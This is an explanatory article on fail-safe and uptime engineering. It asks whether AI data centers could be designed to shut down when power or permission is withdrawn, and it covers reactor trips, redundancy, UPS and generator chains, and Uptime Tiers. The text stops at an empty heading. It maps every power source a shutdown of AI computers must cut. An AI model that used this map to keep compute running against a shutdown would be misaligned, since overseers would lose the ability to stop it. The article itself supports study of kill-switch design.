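# Data center uptime engineering and fail-safe shutdown: could AI facilities be built to stop when power or permission is lost?

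## Fail-safe design and uptime design

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a broken part or a loss of power leaves it in a state where it can do little harm. For many machines, that state is a standstill. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so they clamp on when air leaks out of the brake pipe.

Uptime design also plans for parts to fail, but unlike fail-safe design, it aims to keep the system running normally. Its best-known use is in data centers, which are buildings or campuses that house large numbers of computers along with the power equipment, cooling and network links they need. A good data center can lose a cable, a pump or its whole connection to the electricity grid without its users noticing.

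### The safe state

A system's safe state is the condition it should end up in when something fails. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, defines it as the state in which the risk of harm is gone or low enough. The safe state therefore depends on the hazard, as Lundteigen's examples show. An oil or gas plant should shut down, since many of its hazards escalate quickly if the process continues. Some chemical plants should run until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway reaction. An aircraft should keep flying to the nearest airport. A car's airbag should release, although this would be undesirable in normal driving. For such cases, Lundteigen advises choosing the safe state that suits the most critical operating mode.

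A device is fail-safe if it goes to its safe state by itself when a foreseeable fault occurs, such as loss of power or a signal. Where the safe state is "off", whether a shutdown circuit is fail-safe depends largely on whether such a loss triggers an automatic shutdown, or "trip". A de-energize-to-trip circuit needs power or a signal to keep the system running, so losing it stops the system. An energize-to-trip circuit needs power or a signal to stop the system, so a broken wire leaves the system running.

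Nuclear reactors are the standard example of fail-safe design. Control rods absorb neutrons, and a reactor's chain reaction stops when they are fully in the core. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, and the rods drop when the current stops. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a large pressurized water reactor, describes 89 control rod drives of this kind. It classes the power supply to their coils as not safety-related because, if the supply fails, gravity drops the rods and the reactor shuts down.

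Engineers sometimes have to use energize-to-trip, in which the safety action needs power, even though it seems a poor choice by comparison. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* describes a valve that stays shut in normal operation and that a motor must open to relieve dangerous pressure. If the power fails when the valve needs to open, the pressure stays. Engineers who build such a system may have to add backup power, include the power supply in their failure calculations and test more often.

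De-energize-to-trip doesn't protect against every fault either. It handles breaks well but not parts that stick. The safety firm exida points out that a short across a switch is dangerous in a de-energize-to-trip circuit, because current keeps flowing after the switch should have cut it. The same short in an energize-to-trip circuit starts the shutdown.

### Spurious trips and failures on demand

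A shutdown system can go wrong in two ways. It can stop the plant when no stop is needed, which is called a spurious trip, or it can do nothing when a stop is needed, which is called a failure on demand. Operators notice a spurious trip because the plant stops, but the fault that causes a failure on demand may stay hidden for years, until the system is needed.

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two such hidden failures in 1983. On February 22 and again on February 25, both of the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn undervoltage relays, which should open a breaker when they lose voltage, and attributes the wear to improper maintenance. The de-energize-to-trip principle was sound, but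 the mechanism stuck in both breakers at once.

The damage from spurious trips is less obvious. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list lost production, extra stress on equipment, the added risk of an accident during restart, and false alarms that reduce confidence in the system. The loss of confidence matters because people who distrust a shutdown system have a motive to bypass it.

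Adding a second switch to a single-switch de-energize-to-trip circuit makes either failed shutdowns or false shutdowns rarer, but makes the other more likely. If the switches are in series, either can cut the current, so one stuck switch no longer prevents a shutdown, but there are two switches that might open for no reason. If they are in parallel, both must open to cut the current, so one false opening does no harm, but one stuck switch prevents a shutdown. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) compares such arrangements using illustrative figures. The table converts its spurious trip rates into years, assuming they are rates per hour.

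| Switches that must open to cause a stop | Chance of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3.3% | 25 years |
| 1 of 2 (in series) | 0.14% | 13 years |
| 2 of 2 (in parallel) | 6.6% | 39,000 years |
| 2 of 3 | 0.43% | 13,000 years |

If any *k* of *n* switches can cause a stop by opening, the system can still stop on demand with *n* − *k* of them stuck closed, and *k* − 1 can open falsely without causing a stop. These two tolerances add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of switches, a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. Tolerating both kinds of failure takes more switches, which is why two-out-of-three arrangements are popular in plants that need high safety and cannot accept frequent stops.

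The last two rows of the table are too good to be true, though. They assume that the switches fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand allow for common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Their approximation for the spurious trip rate of a two-out-of-three group, counting only the switches' own false openings, is

$$\text{rate} \approx 6\,[(1-\beta)\lambda]^2\,T + \beta\lambda$$

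where λ is the rate at which one switch opens falsely, *T* is the time it takes to repair, and β is the fraction of false openings that have a shared cause. Set β to zero and *T* to 72 hours, and the formula returns the Kenexis figure. Let just 5% of false openings have a shared cause, and 13,000 years shrinks to about 490. Nearly all of what is left comes from the second term, which no amount of repair work will reduce. The same thing happens to failures on demand, as Salem's two breakers showed.

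### Why data centers treat "running" as safe

Most people who depend on a data center are somewhere else, so the hazard for them is loss of service. A hospital may keep its patient records there, a bank may process card payments through it, and an emergency service may use it to route calls. The owners therefore treat "running" as the safe state, buy batteries and generators to maintain it, and have reason to see an emergency power-off button as another possible cause of an outage.

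Uptime design is, in one respect, the inverse of fail-safe design. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a group needing *k* of *n* devices to carry out a shutdown needs *n* − *k* + 1 of *n* to avoid a spurious one. For example, if a rack of computers has two power feeds and either can carry the whole load, one feed is enough to keep the rack running, but both must open to stop it. That shutdown is the 2-of-2 row of the table, which has the highest chance of failure on demand. A shutdown also has to cut any further power paths the owner adds for uptime.

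Uptime engineers plan for failure just as fail-safe engineers do, though the term "fail-safe" suggests otherwise. Both choose a state and design the system so that faults end there, but they guard against different hazards. A data center is designed to keep running after a fault, much as an airliner is designed to keep flying after an engine fails, and people don't consider that airliner design unsafe.

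Fail-safe design and uptime design also differ in their energy needs. A weight or a spring can switch a machine off and keep it off without power, but a processor needs continuous power to compute. For devices that cannot be fail-safe by construction, Lundteigen's rule is to add redundancy in their power supply or other energy source, for example with local batteries. A data center does this for an entire building. However, a standby generator, like the motor that opens the relief valve, must act when needed, and a fault that prevents it from starting can go unnoticed until the grid fails.

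### A reactor needs both

Inserting the control rods stops a reactor's chain reaction, but the fragments of split atoms are still radioactive and keep heating the fuel. According to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this decay heat starts at roughly 7% of the reactor's operating power, falls to about 2% within an hour and reaches 1% within a day. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore still produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) notes that in a large plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, 1% is still 30 megawatts, and that without cooling the fuel will heat up until it melts.

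A reactor's control rods must drop if power is lost, but its cooling must keep running. US federal regulations set out both requirements in one list of design criteria. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses energy or becomes disconnected. Criteria 34 and 35 require cooling systems that work on onsite power alone or on grid power alone, even if one component has failed. Criterion 17 also requires two physically independent circuits from the grid. The U.S. EPR design has four separate emergency cooling trains in four buildings, each able to do the whole job. An expensive data center's specification could include much of the same redundancy.

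At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the systems designed to stop the reactors worked, but the backup power systems that had to keep running failed. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the ground shook. The earthquake cut off grid power, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami arrived and flooded generators, switchgear and batteries together, a clear example of common-cause failure.

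Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor by condensing its steam and returning the water. Its control circuit was designed to be fail-safe. When the circuit lost power, it commanded all four valves to close, as it would for a broken pipe. Closing them is the correct response to a leak, but no pipe had broken, and for a reactor with no other cooling it was close to the worst available response. How far the two innermost valves closed depends on the order in which the power supplies failed, and nobody will know for certain until someone can inspect them, but the unit essentially lost all cooling. The operators took about three hours to understand this fully. In Unit 2, operators had started a different cooling system just before the power failed. Its valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it.

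Computers are much easier to stop than reactors because they have no equivalent of decay heat. When a processor loses power, it stops producing heat almost at once, leaving only the warmth already in the metal and coolant. The order of shutdown still matters, because processors that keep running after their cooling has failed will overheat. But once the computers are off, the cooling can stop too. If "off" were its safe state, a data center would need an equivalent of the control rods that drop to shut down a reactor, but not of the systems that keep the reactor's cooling pumps running afterward.

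### "Off" as the safe state for AI computers

Treating "off" as the safe state for some AI computers would mean guarding against a different hazard, computers that keep running when they should not, because the AI system on them is doing harm or because whoever authorizes it to run has withdrawn permission. Policymakers have begun to propose mandatory "kill switches" to address this hazard. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, likens these switches to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants.

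Failing toward "off" would suit only some computers. A computer that routes emergency calls should still be designed to keep running through faults. A cluster that is training a new model may have no outside users, though a sudden stop would delay the work and cost its owner money. For such a cluster, "off" could mean that the processors have no power, the stored data is intact, and only a deliberate human act can restart the machine.

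On offshore oil and gas platforms, Lundteigen writes, the emergency shutdown system responds to the most severe events by disconnecting the main power and then, after a delay, the uninterruptible power supplies, leaving the platform completely dark. Their batteries keep equipment running through a power failure, so the shutdown system must be able to disconnect them too. An AI facility designed to stop when power or permission is lost would have to disconnect much more backup equipment, all of it installed to keep the facility running.

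## How a data center keeps its computers powered

A large data center takes electricity from the grid at tens of thousands of volts, and its processors run on about one volt. A chain of transformers, switches and converters brings the voltage down. The owner connects batteries and generators to that chain at several points, and anyone who wants to stop the computers has to know where those points are.

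### From the grid to the chip

Many large AI sites distribute power at 34.5 kilovolts, according to Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 white paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers joined by metal bars, divides the supply among the buildings, and transformers lower it to 480 volts. A transfer switch connects each block of equipment to either the utility or the generators. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries or flywheels keep the equipment running if the utility fails, until the generators take over. From there it goes to a distribution unit, a cabinet of smaller breakers that feeds the rows of racks. Some sites put the transfer switch before the transformer.

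In the rack, power supplies convert the alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) at about 50 volts. Converters on the server boards step that down to around 12 volts, and a voltage regulator beside each processor brings it to about 1 volt (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators. These losses compound, so 77–85% of the power entering the chain reaches the chips.

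| Part | What it does | How it can fail | Effect on the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | Supplies normal power | Line fault or blackout | On, from batteries and then generators |
| Switchgear breaker | Cuts off a faulty circuit | Trips needlessly | On, if another path can carry the load |
| Switchgear breaker | Cuts off a faulty circuit | Sticks closed | On |
| Transfer switch | Connects the load to utility or generator | Stays on the dead source | On until the batteries run down, then off |
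| Generator | Replaces the utility | Does not start | On until the batteries run down, then off |
| UPS | Carries the load between sources | Converter fault | On, fed directly by the utility |
| Distribution unit | Splits the supply among racks | Main breaker trips | On, through the racks' other feeds |
| Rack power supply | Converts AC to DC | Burns out | On, through the spare supplies |
| Voltage regulator | Feeds a processor at about 1 volt | Burns out | Off, for that processor or board |

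The last row is the only one where a single failure immediately switches off a processor, and that failure affects only one processor or board. Higher up the chain, where a failure could stop thousands of machines, owners install spare units (N+1) or a complete second set (2N).

The second set helps only if the computers can draw on it. Traver's *Mission Related*, a 2017 slide deck from the data center certifier Uptime Institute, points out that a server with one power cord can defeat the purpose of a building with two power paths. NVIDIA's current AI racks have four power feeds, any three of which can carry the full load. A rack running at reduced power might keep running on two, so stopping it reliably requires disconnecting all four.

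Breakers and transfer switches also tend to hold their position when they lose control power. A mechanical latch keeps a breaker's contacts closed without electricity, so the breaker stays closed unless the owner has fitted a release that opens it when voltage is lost. Most transfer switches hold their position in the same way. The ordinary power path is therefore energize-to-trip, meaning that using it to stop the computers requires a powered signal.

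### How a UPS works

In a double-conversion UPS, a rectifier turns the incoming AC into DC, and an inverter turns it back into AC for the computers. The batteries connect to the DC link between them. When the grid fails, the rectifier stops and the batteries feed the inverter instead. No switch has to operate, so the computers' power isn't interrupted. Converting all the power twice wastes some energy.

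A standby UPS avoids most of that loss by passing grid power straight through and switching to its battery only when the grid fails. Viktor Vogman, writing for the trade publisher How2Power, notes that detecting the failure and switching over usually takes several milliseconds, during which the server's own power supply has to keep it running. He considers standby UPSs usually insufficient for corporate data centers, where downtime is expensive, but says the design has returned as battery modules built into the servers' power shelves.

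Inverters can fail or overload, so a double-conversion UPS normally includes a static bypass, a path around the converters controlled by a semiconductor switch (called "static" because it has no moving parts). If the inverter fails, the switch connects the computers directly to the incoming supply within milliseconds. The computers stay on but lose the UPS's protection. If the grid is also down at that moment, the bypass has no power to deliver and the computers shut off. Switching off a UPS may not switch off the computers it supplies, because many units also go to bypass when an operator turns off the inverter, and a separate manual bypass keeps the computers powered while technicians work on the UPS.

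A static transfer switch uses similar semiconductors to move a load between two live sources, such as the outputs of two UPSs, fast enough that the equipment does not restart. If its control fails, it usually leaves the load on the source it was already using. With AC, the two supplies must be in phase for the switch to move between them cleanly. DC has no phase to match, so Huntington and Tu expect such switches to be simpler and more reliable in future DC buildings. They describe four power blocks backed by a fifth "catcher" block, which takes over when one of the four fails.

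### A utility outage, second by second

Traver defines an outage as the computers going down, and classes a loss of utility power as an "expected event", like a hot day.

Capacitors in the server power supplies can carry the load by themselves for the first few milliseconds of an outage. Infineon's *Energy buffer circuit for hold-up extension and grid current shaping* (2025) gives 20 milliseconds as the typical hold-up time. In a 2026 article, Vogman describes power supplies that keep running through a power loss of up to one AC cycle, which is 17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Servers depend on this reserve if they are powered through a standby UPS or a static transfer switch, but hardly need it with a double-conversion UPS.

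The UPS batteries then carry the load, usually for minutes at most. Meanwhile, the transfer switch's controller waits briefly before signaling the generators to start, since many dips in grid voltage end by themselves. Cummins' *10-Second Time to Readiness* (2024) describes a delay of about one second as adequate for most applications. After that, the engine has to crank, come up to speed and produce a steady voltage before the switch moves the load to generator power.

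NFPA 110, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for emergency and standby power, classifies systems by how long the load side of the transfer switch may go without power. Schneider Electric's *How to demonstrate backup power readiness* lists types of 10, 60 and 120 seconds, along with an uninterruptible type and a manual type with no limit. Cummins points out that the 10 seconds include detecting the outage, the deliberate delay and the transfer, so the engine has less than 10 seconds to get ready. Data centers typically specify the 10-second type, according to *NFPA 110 Generator Requirements for Data Centers and Hospitals*, a guide from the generator vendor Nixon Power.

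If a generator takes ten seconds to start, a five-minute battery lasts thirty times as long as the start takes. That leaves time for a slow engine or a second attempt, but little time for technicians to repair a generator that won't run. Cooling often has no such margin. In Traver's scheme, the pumps and chillers draw their power upstream of the UPS, so they stop until the generators take over unless they have their own batteries. The Uptime Institute requires continuous cooling only in its highest class.

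Once the generators are carrying the load, fuel limits how long they can run. According to Nixon Power, data centers usually specify enough for 24 to 72 hours or more, and tanker deliveries can extend that. The Uptime Institute requires data centers in its two highest classes to use engines that the manufacturer rates to run without a time limit. When grid power returns, the transfer switch normally waits until the voltage is steady before moving the load back, and the batteries recharge.

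The same sequence can begin when the grid is only unsteady. According to Eaton's *Data center A Good Grid Citizen* (2025), Eaton's UPSs can carry the full load without using their batteries while the grid voltage is up to 15% below normal, and can share the load between grid and batteries until it is 30% below. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes another control scheme, which counts voltage dips and moves the load off the grid after three within a minute. The load then stays off the grid until someone transfers it back by hand. This scheme contributed to a large loss of load in Virginia in July 2024.

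A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. After a routine disturbance on a transmission line, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), the grid operator for a region that includes Northern Virginia. The first disconnections disturbed the grid's voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM found that total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The grid suddenly lost load, although the data centers had only changed their source of power. PJM has since proposed rules that would require large computing loads to stay connected through such disturbances, starting in January 2027.

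If someone opened a site's utility breaker, the batteries would pick up the load, the generators would start, and the computers would keep running.

### Whether a lost signal starts the generators

Loss of power triggers the usual generator start circuit, as it does a reactor's control rods, but only at the transfer switch end. Snyder's *Cat® EMCP 4 Start Signal Monitoring*, from the manufacturer Caterpillar, explains that utility power holds a relay contact open in the transfer switch. When the utility fails, the contact closes by itself and completes a circuit to the generator's controller, which starts the engine. If the wire between the switch and the controller is broken, closing the contact has no effect and the generator doesn't start. Owners might not discover such a break until an emergency, according to Dierksheide's *Monitoring Standby Generators*, a 2021 paper from the manufacturer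 Kohler.

If the contact is reversed so that utility power holds it closed, opening it starts the engine, and so does a broken wire. But a short circuit between the two wires then acts like a closed contact, so the generator will not start when the utility fails.

Since 2017 the US National Electrical Code has required certain emergency systems to monitor this wiring for both faults. ASCO Power's *Engine Start Monitoring Overview* quotes the rule: "Loss of integrity shall start the generator(s)." Caterpillar's version uses a pair of contacts that should always be in opposite states. If the controller reads the same state on both, it raises an alarm and starts the engine. ASCO Power warns that such three-wire arrangements can still miss some breaks.

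Unlike the common circuit, the monitored one starts the generator when a signal is lost. The rule applies to emergency systems that power life-safety equipment. According to Dierksheide's summary, the 2020 edition limited the generator provision to buildings with assembly space for at least 1,000 people, schools with more than 300 occupants, and buildings over 75 feet tall, with a similar rule for fire pumps. A low building full of servers may well be exempt, in which case its owner can choose either circuit. If the owner chose monitored wiring, cutting the control cables to stop the facility would start its generators.

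### What AI sites have changed

Training a large model puts an unusual load on the power chain because thousands of processors calculate in step, pause together to exchange results, and then resume. Mughees and colleagues report that these pauses can make a facility's power draw fall from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and rise again just as quickly. During the training of Meta's Llama models, the swings reached tens of megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that engineers responded with a software setting that fills the pauses with dummy calculations, and estimates that the wasted energy would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale.

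Storing energy is a less wasteful way to smooth swings in power demand. Capacitors take up about half the volume of the power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks and hold 65 joules for each processor. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that they cut peak draw from the grid by 30% in NVIDIA's own test. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that supercapacitors, unlike batteries, can charge and discharge very often with little wear, which makes capacitors well suited to this job. For slower swings, some owners install large batteries for the whole site. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus facility in Memphis.

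The prototype rack power supply in *EasyRider* (2026) goes further. When a rack's power use drops by 80%, the prototype reduces the draw from the grid gradually, over 30 seconds or more. An NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack draws up to 230 kilowatts. If a rack drawing that much cut its use by 80% and its draw from the grid fell evenly over 30 seconds, the storage would have to absorb about 0.77 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the rack at full power for 12 seconds. Such smoothing would also make it harder to check from outside whether a facility had stopped, since the utility meter could show a gradual decline for half a minute after the processors had gone idle.

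Backup batteries are also moving into or beside the racks. NVIDIA's first power rack, a cabinet that stands next to the computers, has an optional set of four battery units that can supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. That is long enough for a ten-second generator start, but with much less margin than a five-minute UPS. Rack batteries are connected after the building's UPS and distribution units, so at a site that has them, the processors would still have power for about a minute after every breaker in the electrical rooms was opened.

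The power rack is part of a wider change from AC to 800-volt DC distribution, mainly to reduce current. Song and colleagues calculate that a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. At 800 volts, it needs only 1,250. Huntington and Tu scheduled the power rack for production in the third quarter of 2026. Power conversion for whole clusters of racks is to follow from late 2027, and they also plan a version for entire data halls. They present these as additions to AC distribution, which remains the default.

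Direct current (DC) is harder to interrupt than alternating current, which passes through zero twice in every cycle and so helps to put out the arc between a switch's opening contacts. An arc in a DC circuit can keep burning. Huntington and Tu address this with faster semiconductor breakers and with connectors that carry no power while a technician plugs or unplugs them. In the cluster version, a contactor (a heavy relay) upstream of each rack cable is open by default and closes only when it receives a signal that the connector has locked in place. In the power rack, any break in a similar circuit switches off the cable.

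These interlocks protect technicians who handle the cables, but electrically they are de-energize-to-trip circuits in the power supply of an AI rack. The power rack's batteries also feed the computers through the interlocked cable, so losing the signal cuts off both battery and grid power. In the same white paper, uptime takes priority over shutdown where only qualified electricians have access. If the insulation on the main DC distribution deteriorates, the monitoring equipment may raise an alarm without an immediate shutdown, "to maintain service continuity".

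Some AI sites are also building their own power plants, because a grid connection can take years. Data Center Frontier's *Policy Shock* (2026) cites industry estimates that roughly a third of new US data center projects are considering on-site or private power, and says that developers now routinely model gas turbines, fuel cells and small local grids. Song and colleagues report that since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required new data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes or more to provide generation on site or nearby.

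Unlike a standby generator, a turbine that supplies everyday power is already running, so a shutdown cannot work by preventing it from starting. A pipeline can also feed it for as long as the gas flows. A site with no grid connection cannot lose utility power, so a shutdown triggered by that loss would never begin.

### Every source that has to go

Consider a data center with a load of 100 megawatts and a UPS battery sized for five minutes. The energy available to the load is

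$$100\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5}{60}\ \text{h} \approx 8.3\ \text{MWh}$$

or 30 billion joules. The battery has to hold somewhat more than this, to allow for conversion losses and aging. The table applies the same calculation to the other stores, supposing in each case that the store carries the whole load. Few sites would have all of them.

| Source | Time at 100 MW | Energy delivered | What isolates it |
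|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feeds and ties to neighboring halls | No limit | No limit | Opening the breaker on every feed |
| On-site turbines, fuel cells or solar panels | While gas or sunlight lasts | No fixed limit | Shutting them down and opening their breakers |
| Standby generators | 24–72 hours on stored fuel | 2,400–7,200 MWh | Stopping the engines, blocking a restart and opening their breakers |
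| Site battery | Depends on its size | Depends on its size | Opening its breaker |
| UPS batteries or flywheels | 5 minutes | 8.3 MWh | Opening the UPS output, with every bypass open too |
| Rack batteries | 60 seconds | 1.7 MWh | Disconnecting them at each rack |
| Smoothing capacitors in NVIDIA's power rack | 0.07 seconds | 1.8 kWh | Nothing: the load drains them |
| Ordinary hold-up capacitors | 0.02 seconds | 0.6 kWh | Nothing: the load drains them |

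The five-minute figure assumes full power. If the processors fell to 20–25% of full power, the level Mughees and colleagues give for idle equipment, and the rest of the load fell in proportion, the same battery would last 20 to 25 minutes. Waiting for the batteries to run down is therefore a poor way to stop a facility, because they last longer under a lighter load, and some of the computers may still be doing the work that somebody wants to stop.

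Generators need particular care because a utility failure leaves their start signal on. The US standard NFPA 110 requires a remote manual stop, according to Caterpillar's *NFPA 110 2016 design considerations*. The 2023 US electrical code, as an electrician quotes it in the forum thread *Emergency Power off (EPO) button for Generac generator*, requires an emergency stop outside the equipment room for generators above 15 kilowatts, with an exception for houses. These stop buttons shut down the generator's engine but not the other power sources.

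A shutdown system could instead leave the power sources alone and cut the power close to the racks, downstream of most of the equipment in the table. This would require many switches. If the whole 100 megawatts went to 230-kilowatt racks, there would be about 435 racks with four feeds each, so the shutdown would have to open about 1,740 circuits. The cluster version of NVIDIA's DC design would need fewer switches. Each cluster has four 1.6-megawatt power centers and can deliver 4.8 megawatts with one of them out of service, so the same load would need 21 clusters, or 84 power centers. Any batteries downstream of the power centers would still need their own switches.

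Once the last battery is disconnected, the capacitors keep the processors running at full load for less than a tenth of a second. The capacitors can remain dangerous to people for much longer, because they may still hold a charge after the power supply stops working. Infineon tells technicians to wait five minutes after removing power from its test boards before working on them, and warns that the capacitors may still be charged when the indicator lights are off.

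## Redundancy levels, Uptime Tiers, and AI sites that buy less backup

The more spare equipment a data center's owner buys, the more breakers, batteries and generators a shutdown has to deal with. Engineers measure spare equipment against N, the minimum number of units that can carry the full load. If a hall needs four generators, an N design has four and can't run at full load if one fails. An N+1 design has five, so any one can fail or be out for repair. A 2N design has eight, in two complete sets. Traver counts only the building's equipment toward N, not redundancy in the computing itself, such as a second copy of a service running in another city.

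The five generators of an N+1 design may all feed the same switchgear, and a fault there can cut off all five. The two sets of a 2N design normally have their own switchgear and cables, so the owner gets a spare path as well as spare machines. The drawback is that each set normally runs at no more than half its capacity. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators which level was most common for their power equipment in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, and 44% said 2N while 40% said N+1.

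### The four Tiers

The Uptime Institute sorts data centers into four Tiers by what they must survive. The table combines the definitions in the institute's *Tier Certification* with Traver's list of remaining risks.

| Tier | Name | What the computers must run through | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic capacity | Loss of utility power | Maintenance, or a failure in the equipment or the distribution path |
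| II | Redundant capacity components | The same, with spare units for some failures | Maintenance, a failure in the distribution path, and some equipment failures |
| III | Concurrently maintainable | Planned removal of any component or path | An unplanned equipment failure or an operator's mistake |
| IV | Fault tolerant | Any single equipment failure or path interruption | An emergency power-off, fire suppression or sabotage |

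Tier III requires that technicians be able to take any valve, panel or cable out of service for planned work while the computers run, but a valve that bursts without warning may still stop them. Traver says that Tier III does not eliminate single points of failure. Maintenance is also risky because it uses up the spare equipment. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that in late 2025 a procedural error during work on a cooling system caused a chiller failure at a CyrusOne data center. The resulting 11-hour outage disrupted trading systems around the world.

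A Tier IV site must still have N units working after any single failure, and it must respond to the failure without human help. It also needs continuous cooling and physical separation between its redundant systems, so that a fire or flood in one room doesn't disable both. A site can meet these requirements with less equipment than 2N. The Tier IV generator plant in Traver's slides needs two engines and has three, where 2N would require four. DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications* reports that fewer sites hold Tier IV certificates because many operators don't think they need that much fault tolerance.

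Tier III adds a second power path, which a shutdown also has to cut. Siemens' brochure *The quest for 99.999%*, which summarizes the tier requirements, lists one path from the UPS to the computers at Tiers I and II, and two simultaneously active paths at Tiers III and IV.

### Certification and its exceptions

Only the Uptime Institute certifies sites against its Tiers, and Uptime Institute (2021) describes three stages. Its consultants first review all the design documents, and the design certificate lasts two years. Once the building is finished, they compare it with the drawings and watch a series of tests, ending with a complete "pull the plug" test. They can then assess how the owner runs the site, including staffing, training and maintenance.

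The building stage matters because contractors build more than 85% of data center designs incorrectly, according to the Uptime Institute, which sells the inspections. Even if that figure is too high, an owner who advertises a certificate for the design alone has shown only that the drawings were good.

A facility passes the pull-the-plug test only if its computers stay on, so one that halted whenever utility power failed could not pass. A facility might pass if it ran on its generators during the outage and halted only when it lost a separate holding signal (a continuous signal that permits the processors to stay powered).

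The Tier rules also let an owner install a control that turns everything off and still keep the highest rating, Tier IV. Uptime counts most human errors as failures that a Tier IV site has to withstand, but Traver lists several exceptions. One is the activation, deliberate or accidental, of an emergency power-off (EPO), a control that disconnects the computers, and usually their cooling, in a room or zone. Certain activations of the fire suppression system are also exempt, as are intentional sabotage and a failure to connect the computers properly.

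These exceptions are listed under human error, but a shutdown circuit can also trip because one of its own parts fails, which looks much more like the single equipment failure that Tier IV is supposed to survive. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit with only one switch, a fault in that switch could cause a shutdown. A two-out-of-three arrangement would tolerate one faulty switch, though not necessarily a fault elsewhere in the circuit, so a fail-to-off design may be compatible with a Tier IV rating.

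In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, the share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that wider use of these systems and accidental activations may both have contributed.

### TIA-942 and EN 50600

Two other standards use similar four-level scales. One is TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association. In Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*, the third level of both TIA-942 and the Uptime Tiers has N+1 equipment and several distribution paths, with one active at a time. The chart also lists a raised floor at that level. The Uptime Institute avoids prescribing such features and accepts any design that achieves the required result.

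The European standard EN 50600 and its international counterpart, ISO 22237, define four classes of power supply that follow the same order as the Uptime Tiers. According to Siemens, Class 1 has one source and one path. Class 2 adds a redundant source but keeps the single path, which remains a single point of failure. Class 3 has several paths, so technicians can work on one while another carries the load. Class 4 has to tolerate any single event without losing power.

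### Availability and shared failures

Availability is the fraction of time for which a system works:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average running time before a failure. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to restore service afterward. A power path that runs for 9,990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 hours a year.

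A rack with two such paths, either of which can carry its full load, loses power only when both are down. If the paths fail independently, that happens 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. The rack has power 99.9999% of the time and loses it for about 32 seconds a year.

Suppose instead that 5% of failures hit both paths at once. The cause might be a flood, or the same software fault in two identical controllers. Writing *U* for the fraction of time that one path is down, and β again for the shared fraction,

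$$U_{\text{both}} \approx [(1-\beta)U]^2 + \beta U = 0.0000009 + 0.00005 \approx 0.000051$$

Availability falls to about 99.995%, or 27 minutes of downtime a year, roughly 50 times as much as before. The shared failures cause nearly all of that downtime, so a third path would barely help if the same events disabled it too.

Equipment that owners install for uptime can itself cause several systems to fail at once. In 2025, a lithium-ion battery overheated and started a fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data, according to Donnellan and colleagues' outage analysis.

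The Uptime Institute used to quote expected downtime per year alongside its Tiers, but it removed the figures in 2009. It explains that how people operate a site can greatly affect availability, however good the design. Its later surveys support this. In 2026, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and the most common form was staff failing to follow procedures. The worked example shows another difficulty, since its result depends almost entirely on β, which nobody can determine from a drawing.

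Vendors attach percentages to the Tiers anyway, but they disagree on the figures. Flexential gives Tier IV availability as at least 99.995%, which allows up to 26 minutes of downtime a year. Siemens gives it as 99.99%, with 0.8 hours (48 minutes) of downtime a year. Both percentages are lower than the 99.999% in the title of Siemens' brochure.

An availability percentage also doesn't show how often failures happen, which matters a great deal for AI training. Suppose the power fails ten times a year for one second each time, and a training cluster needs an hour after each failure to restart and redo the lost work. The power is available 99.99997% of the time, but the cluster is available only 99.89% of the time. A UPS with a few minutes of battery would prevent all ten stops, but it would do much less for a site with one long outage a year and no generators.

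### What causes outages

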